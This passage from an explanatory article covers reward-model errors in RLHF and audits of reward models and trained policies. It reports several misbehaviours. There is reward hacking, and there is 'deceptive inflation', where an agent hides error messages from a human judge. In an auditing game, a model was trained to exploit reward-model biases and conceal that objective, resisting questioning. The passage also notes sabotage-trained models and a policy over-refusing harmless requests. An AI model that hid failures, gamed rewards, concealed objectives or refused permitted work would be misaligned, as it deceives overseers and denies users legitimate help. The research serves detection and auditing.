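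In the earlier example, the reward model's score is true quality plus an equal amount of random error, so its correlation with true quality is 0.71. Best-of-4 has a χ² of 1.29 and a proxy gain of 1.03, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32. The actual gain is 0.73. For best-of-16, χ² is 7.3 and the formula guarantees no true gain, although the actual gain is 1.25. The bound is low because it has to hold even for the worst errors compatible with the correlation, including rare responses that score highly without being good. Developers also don't know the correlation with the true reward and would have to estimate it from human judgements.

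The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to an answer that becomes far more common. The policy that gives the bad answer 69% of the time has a KL divergence of 5.7 nats but a χ² of about 4,700. In an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37 and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, slightly more than the 16.81 from the best KL penalty, but choosing the best penalty required access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that enough optimisation could exploit even the larger reward model.

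Either penalty leaves the faulty proxy in place, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises this objection against KL control. Correcting the reward can provide a similar guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for a reward repaired by its method is no worse than the reference policy. However, a policy that is no worse than the reference can still be far from the best available one.

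Better data coverage can give a stronger guarantee. The most demanding condition requires the data to cover the answers of every possible policy, while a much weaker one requires them to cover the answers of the best policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that algorithms usually need pessimism (lowering the estimated value of uncertain answers) to succeed under the weaker condition. It also shows that DPO with an added imitation loss can't guarantee success under that condition. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that the weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for a simpler problem than learning from comparisons.

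Developers can't fully check coverage before training because nobody yet knows the best policy's answers, but they can collect comparisons of the trained policy's answers afterwards. In the example with the bad answer, about 43 of 100 fresh pairs would pair that answer with a different one. People would prefer the different answer in about 31 of those 43 pairs, while the reward model would predict that they prefer it in almost none. So 100 fresh comparisons would reveal an error that probably wouldn't show up in 1,000 old ones.

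### When annotators want different things

All these guarantees assume a single true reward behind the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when choices depend on hidden context, meaning information the reward model never sees, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed.

With unlimited data and all pairs of answers equally common, a flexible Bradley-Terry model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often, on average, people prefer an answer to each of the others. If 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the model ranks B first, because B's average is 70% and A's is 60%, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

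| Answer | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (over B) | 60% (over C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (over A) | 100% (over C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (over A) | 0% (over B) | 20% |

The reward model ranks B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the data, A ranks highest instead. Changing which answers annotators compare can therefore change the learned reward even if their preferences stay the same.

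The Borda count can also differ from average benefit. In one of the paper's examples, students give feedback on a chatbot for college applicants. Suppose 80% have well-off families and find information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, a slight nuisance worth −1. The other 20% value it at 10. The average benefit is 1.2, but 80% of the labels favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher.

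The learned ranking matches average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because each choice shows which answer a person prefers and not how much it matters to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that optimising preferences isn't the same as measuring welfare.

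The study also tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. Training on both sets of labels gave a rate of 25.1%. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of that range, reduced the rate to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Preference data can therefore show some signs of hidden disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how to resolve it.

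Pooled labels can also contain cycles. If a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then one two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce those majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) shows that in a real reward model the problem also depends on which answers the model's internal representation distinguishes. A coarser representation may hide a cycle, but it may also hide differences that people care about. Dong finds that training the representation and the reward together doesn't guarantee the best compromise.

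The other theorem, from *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), proves that annotators can manipulate ordinary RLHF with anonymous labels by misreporting their preferences. The paper also shows that the labels affect the policy only through how often each answer wins each comparison, so a group of undecided people and two firmly opposed camps can produce the same policy.

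### When judges can't see what matters

Even one honest judge with stable preferences may reward the wrong behaviour if the judge can't see part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages when it runs a command. If the log doesn't mention a second program, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it and hid the failure.

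Suppose skipping the program is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. If the person sees a log with no error and thinks there is a 10% chance that a failure was hidden, they value the outcome at −0.6. Hiding the error therefore looks 4.4 points better to the person than showing it, although it is 1 point worse. More labels of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of this mistaken preference.

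Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can exploit a human judge's limited observation. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the judge overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and so looks better. In overjustification, it reduces the judge's underestimation but gets worse true results, for example by producing long, unwanted logs to prove that an installation worked. They prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the judge, and RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults.

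Modelling what the judge can see may help. In four tests with simulated judges, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. But some ambiguity can remain even with a perfect model of those beliefs. If a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, comparisons can't determine separate values for the two cases. Without such ambiguity, small mistakes in modelling the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In practice, it may be easier to let some judges inspect the whole system than to model what every judge believes about a log.

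### What "intended" can mean

Whether a learned reward is the intended one depends on what the developer wants it to match. Here "stated policy" means the developer's written rules, not the language model.

| Target | Suitable test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Held-out comparisons, including the current policy's answers | Labellers may have missed something important |
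| Considered judgement | New judgements of the same pairs, with more time, discussion and information | People may still want different things |
| The developer's stated policy | Pairs in which one answer breaks a written rule | The rules may be vague, incomplete or unwise |

Preference data are best for testing the first target, and only for the kinds of answer they cover. A reward model that favours hidden errors may match the labels perfectly, but it would fail the second target once judges saw the whole system. A reward model that favours leaving out information about Pell Grants could meet both targets, because most students may still prefer answers without it after careful thought. It would fail the third target if the developer had promised to serve low-income applicants.

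Recording what users want and teaching the model the intended rule can also require opposite labels. Peng and colleagues corrected labels that came from users' complaints about justified refusals. This made the data a less faithful record of what those users wanted but a better guide to the rule the researchers wanted the model to follow.

Written rules can reduce disagreement by giving every labeller the same standard. They don't help a labeller who can't tell whether an answer breaks them, and someone still has to decide what to do when two rules conflict. A developer who says a reward model is "aligned" should therefore say what it is aligned to and which answers it was tested on.

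## What can audits of reward models and trained policies establish?

An auditor can examine the reward model or the policy trained against it. The reward model is easier to test, because anyone with access can use it to score any answer, as often as they like. But a policy can learn behaviour that its reward doesn't favour, so it needs a separate audit. For example, OpenAI compared scores and found that its Nerdy reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins, but the policy also mentioned goblins under prompts where that reward never applied.

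A clean audit of a reward model shows that its scores were sensible for the answers tested. If auditors draw 3,000 random answers from the current policy and find no serious misjudgement, they can be 95% confident that the reward model badly misjudges fewer than about one in 1,000 of that policy's answers. The estimate doesn't apply once further training changes the policy, because a one-in-1,000 answer can become common.

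A clean audit of a policy shows only that it behaved well on the prompts tested. The reward model may still have errors that the policy hasn't learned to exploit, for instance because its training stopped early. The audit also doesn't show why the policy behaved well, which matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere.

### Searching for misjudged answers

Paired edits test only features that somebody has thought of, and exhaustive token search covers only very short answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe REFORM, which uses a reward model's own scores to search for longer answers that the model scores incorrectly.

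REFORM searches for good answers that score too low by starting with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step it considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and favours those that give the unfinished answer a low reward, while giving some weight to fluency. The finished answer should still be good, because the policy seldom proposes bad continuations, but its score may be very low. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preference labels and favours tokens that give a high reward.

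A new answer counts as a failure if it reverses the ranking of the original pair, for instance if a rewritten good answer scores below the original bad one. Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found especially influential. They added the failures to the training data with the intended labels, enlarging it by about 10%, and trained a new reward model.

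In one example, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings and misplaced capitals. The reward model scored it −1.21, but gave 3.28 and 2.08 to two answers that described ways to carry out the attack. This is a failure if the reward model is supposed to promote safety, although garbled writing deserves some penalty. The dataset also labelled one of the two harmful answers as preferred. REFORM can't detect this kind of mistake because it assumes the original labels are correct.

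The retrained reward models were, on average, less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelling, though they did slightly worse with capitalised words. Their accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. Training from scratch was necessary, because only fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to about 52%.

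Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their search method can't generate every failure and doesn't explain the ones it finds. Considering ten or more tokens at each step found more overrated bad answers but made the text less readable. The method also examines one answer at a time, so it would miss a fault like the repeated "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories. The labels for the new answers depended on how the researchers had trained the policies that wrote them, with language models checking their quality. The researchers suggest that people could label the answers instead, which would make the results more convincing.

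### Breaking a score into features

An auditor may also want to know why an answer received its score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a sum of separate parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Their largest reward model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any answer. Its reward is

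r(x, y) = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is the weight that training gave it.

GPT-4o names each feature after reading passages that activate it. A feature named for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one named for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080. These names can be misleading. The feature named for ethical considerations, with a weight of +0.00071, also activates on a stock closing line that invites further questions. An auditor who trusted the name might not notice that the reward model was rewarding a stock phrase.

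Changing a feature's weight is a better test of what the feature does than reading its name. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety, the scores of safe answers to safety prompts rose and other scores hardly moved. The feature therefore affects the scores its name suggests, but other features may affect them too. *SAFER* (2025) instead tests features by altering the preference data. It selects the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety.

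Making the reward score easier to inspect didn't reduce accuracy. The largest model reached 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The largest model's accuracy fell to 68.4% when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

### A policy that learned more than its reward

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a policy to have a fault for auditors to find. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's chat models, on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalise advice to see a doctor.

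The researchers then used example answers and a simulated reward to train the policy to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving out the other five. They also trained it not to reveal the connection with reward models when questioned.

The policy also started acting on the five unrewarded biases, and even on biases it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models gave higher scores to code blocks. The policy then put needless code blocks in its answer to a question about a different article. It did this more often when the article was about reward models than when it described the tastes of another group, such as mathematicians. All these effects were much weaker without the invented documents. The policy therefore seems to have learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models are said to score highly.

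This is the clearest demonstration that auditing a reward model isn't enough. The simulated reward neither rewarded nor penalized the five biases left out of training, so even a perfect audit of it would have given no reason to expect them in the trained policy.

### Which teams found the hidden objective?

Four teams then investigated the policy, knowing nothing about its training. To succeed, a team had to trace the strange behaviour to the supposed reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the policy had learned about these biases. After that discovery, finding the full list was easy.

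| Team | Access | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Only the ability to query the model | More than 14 | More than 70 | Failed |

The three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 items in the main training data they received. Team 1's only researcher looked at which features were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours. One of these features was also active on the invented documents.

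Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply as if it were a private note about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team words to search for in the training data. Just before running that search, the team found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that the documents happened to reuse.

Team 4 had the access an outside auditor usually has. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Its report would have described a model with some odd behaviours, and a reader might reasonably have concluded that nothing more serious was wrong.

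The game is good evidence that access to training data helps, but it provides less evidence about the value of interpretability. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data, without using the audited model, for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence. An invented document was the 20th closest match. Autoencoders did have an advantage when the search started from an example of the strange behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, because text search usually failed in those cases.

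The times are not enough to rank the methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size. The task was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the documents stated the biases outright. If a policy picked up a similar tendency from ordinary training, there might be no document describing that tendency.

### A replication that was harder to question

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and released the model and its data. Their model also acted on biases left out of the DPO training, so the original result doesn't depend on one company's model or one training method. Fine-tuning only on high-reward answers produced less of this generalisation.

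Marks and colleagues had trained their model to hide its objective, and they found two ways around that training. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods worked until the researchers trained the model to resist questioning, after which they almost never did. An auditor should therefore put little weight on a model's failure to reveal a hidden objective.

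The replication also used a public sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its features was active on those documents and also when the model exploited several different biases, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But the feature is also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They ran no auditing game, so it is unclear whether a blind team would have recognised the feature's importance.

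### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour. If the policy is optimal under a KL penalty of strength β, the formula behind DPO gives the differences in reward between answers directly. For example, if training moves two answers from equally likely to 73% and 27%, their rewards differ by β · ln(0.73/0.27), or about β. An auditor who doesn't know β can recover these differences only as multiples of β. Real policies are also never exactly optimal, and auditors often have only samples of their answers instead of the probabilities. Recent methods therefore train a new reward model to distinguish the trained policy's answers from the original model's.

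In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this on policies trained to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they treated the trained policy's answer as preferred to the original model's and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward. Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, they estimated a probability distribution over possible rewards rather than a single reward, and updated it in five rounds as they added data. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the recovered reward identified the trained policy's answer 75% to 77% of the time. For policies trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73%.

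The researchers then trained the original model against the recovered reward. The reward from the first round led the policy to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier had. Accuracy may be a poor indicator of this problem, because in a separate comparison a single round of fitting scored 76.0% and five rounds scored 75.2%.

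The distribution did provide a useful warning when Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The recovered reward was more uncertain for the resulting answers than for ordinary ones in roughly 87% of comparisons, while the toxicity classifier's own scores separated the two groups little better than chance. But the method covers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as the researchers acknowledge. If the real reward doesn't have that form, the distribution can become very narrow around a wrong reward.

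In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a neural network for the recovered reward. They trained it to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set that also included four answers from the original model. They repeated this for five policies, each trained against a different known reward model. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the known ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. On average, 91% of the answers in the recovered reward's top tenth were also in the known reward's top tenth.

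Policies trained against the recovered rewards behaved much like the originals. GPT-4 chose their answers over the original policies' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But a copy made with DPO, which doesn't build a separate reward model, was slightly closer to the original. Reproducing a policy's behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the auditor has found the reward behind it.

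Beigi and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features, and looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of reward hacking. One of their policies refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Penalising the suspect features reduced this to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The repair is promising, but the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of a fault to identify the features behind it, so it is better suited to explaining known faults than to discovering new ones.

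### Could the same methods recover an unknown reward?

The experiments show that a policy's answers alone can contain enough information to reconstruct much of its reward. But the researchers knew the real rewards and could check their results against them. This let Beigi and colleagues see, for example, that using more than four comparison answers brought no further improvement. An auditor who didn't know the reward could check a reconstruction only against the policy's behaviour.

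The planted rewards were also unusually easy to isolate. The researchers trained each policy on one reward in one stage of reinforcement learning, and they had the model from just before that stage. A commercial chatbot may go through supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of training with different rewards. Comparing the first model with the last would give a reward that describes all those changes together, and outsiders rarely have the intermediate models that could separate the changes.

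The policy from the auditing game is a harder case. Inverse reinforcement learning would probably find that it favours chocolate in recipes and follows many of the other supposed reward-model biases. But a second policy could have 52 separate habits and no general tendency to do what reward models are said to reward. The two policies could give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so the method would recover the same reward for both. They would differ only on a prompt that described a new bias, and the auditor would have to think to try one.

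For now, it seems reasonable for auditors to use a recovered reward to decide what to test next, but they shouldn't present it as the objective of a policy whose training is unknown.

### What a credible audit report would contain

A credible audit report should first identify what the auditors examined: the version of the reward model, its base model and training data, and the policy trained against it. It should also state what the reward model is supposed to match, and then describe the tests. Researchers have demonstrated some of these tests better than others.

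| Part of the report | What researchers have demonstrated | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks of the current policy's answers | Reliable estimates of how common errors are | Detection of rare errors, or errors that people share |
| Paired edits | Measurement of known biases, such as length and hedging | Discovery of features that nobody has listed |
| Guided search | Discovery of misjudged answers, and partial repair | Coverage of all failures |
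| Feature breakdown | Predictable changes in score after editing a feature | Accurate and complete names for the features |
| Investigation of the policy | Discovery of a planted objective by three teams with training data | Discovery of objectives that no document describes |
| Recovered reward | Approximate recovery of planted rewards | Recovery of unknown rewards after several stages of training |

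Auditors should report unsuccessful searches in as much detail as successful ones. "We found no serious failures" means little unless the reader knows how many prompts the auditors tried, which model generated the answers, how many hours they spent searching and what access they had. Effort can't always make up for missing access, as Team 4's 70 hours of work showed.

The most useful number would be the share of known faults that the same auditors can find. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a reward model has a serious fault, and the auditors never raise false alarms. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 4% if the auditors find 90% of such faults, but only to about 28% if they find 10%.

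Auditors can estimate this share by having a separate team plant faults, as in the auditing game. They need quite a few faults for a precise estimate, since finding 18 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for this kind of test, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't disclose. Anthropic has also run a blind game with three models that it trained to sabotage the company's work, though it didn't train them to hide the sabotage. These tests concern trained policies, and nobody seems to have published a comparable detection rate for audits of reward models. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured rate is probably too high.

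Auditors should also state when their report stops being valid. A new audit is needed when the reward model changes or is used with a different policy. Even with the same reward model and policy, the developer would need to check new answers as training continues, because a KL limit can't rule out a large increase in how often the policy gives one rare answer.
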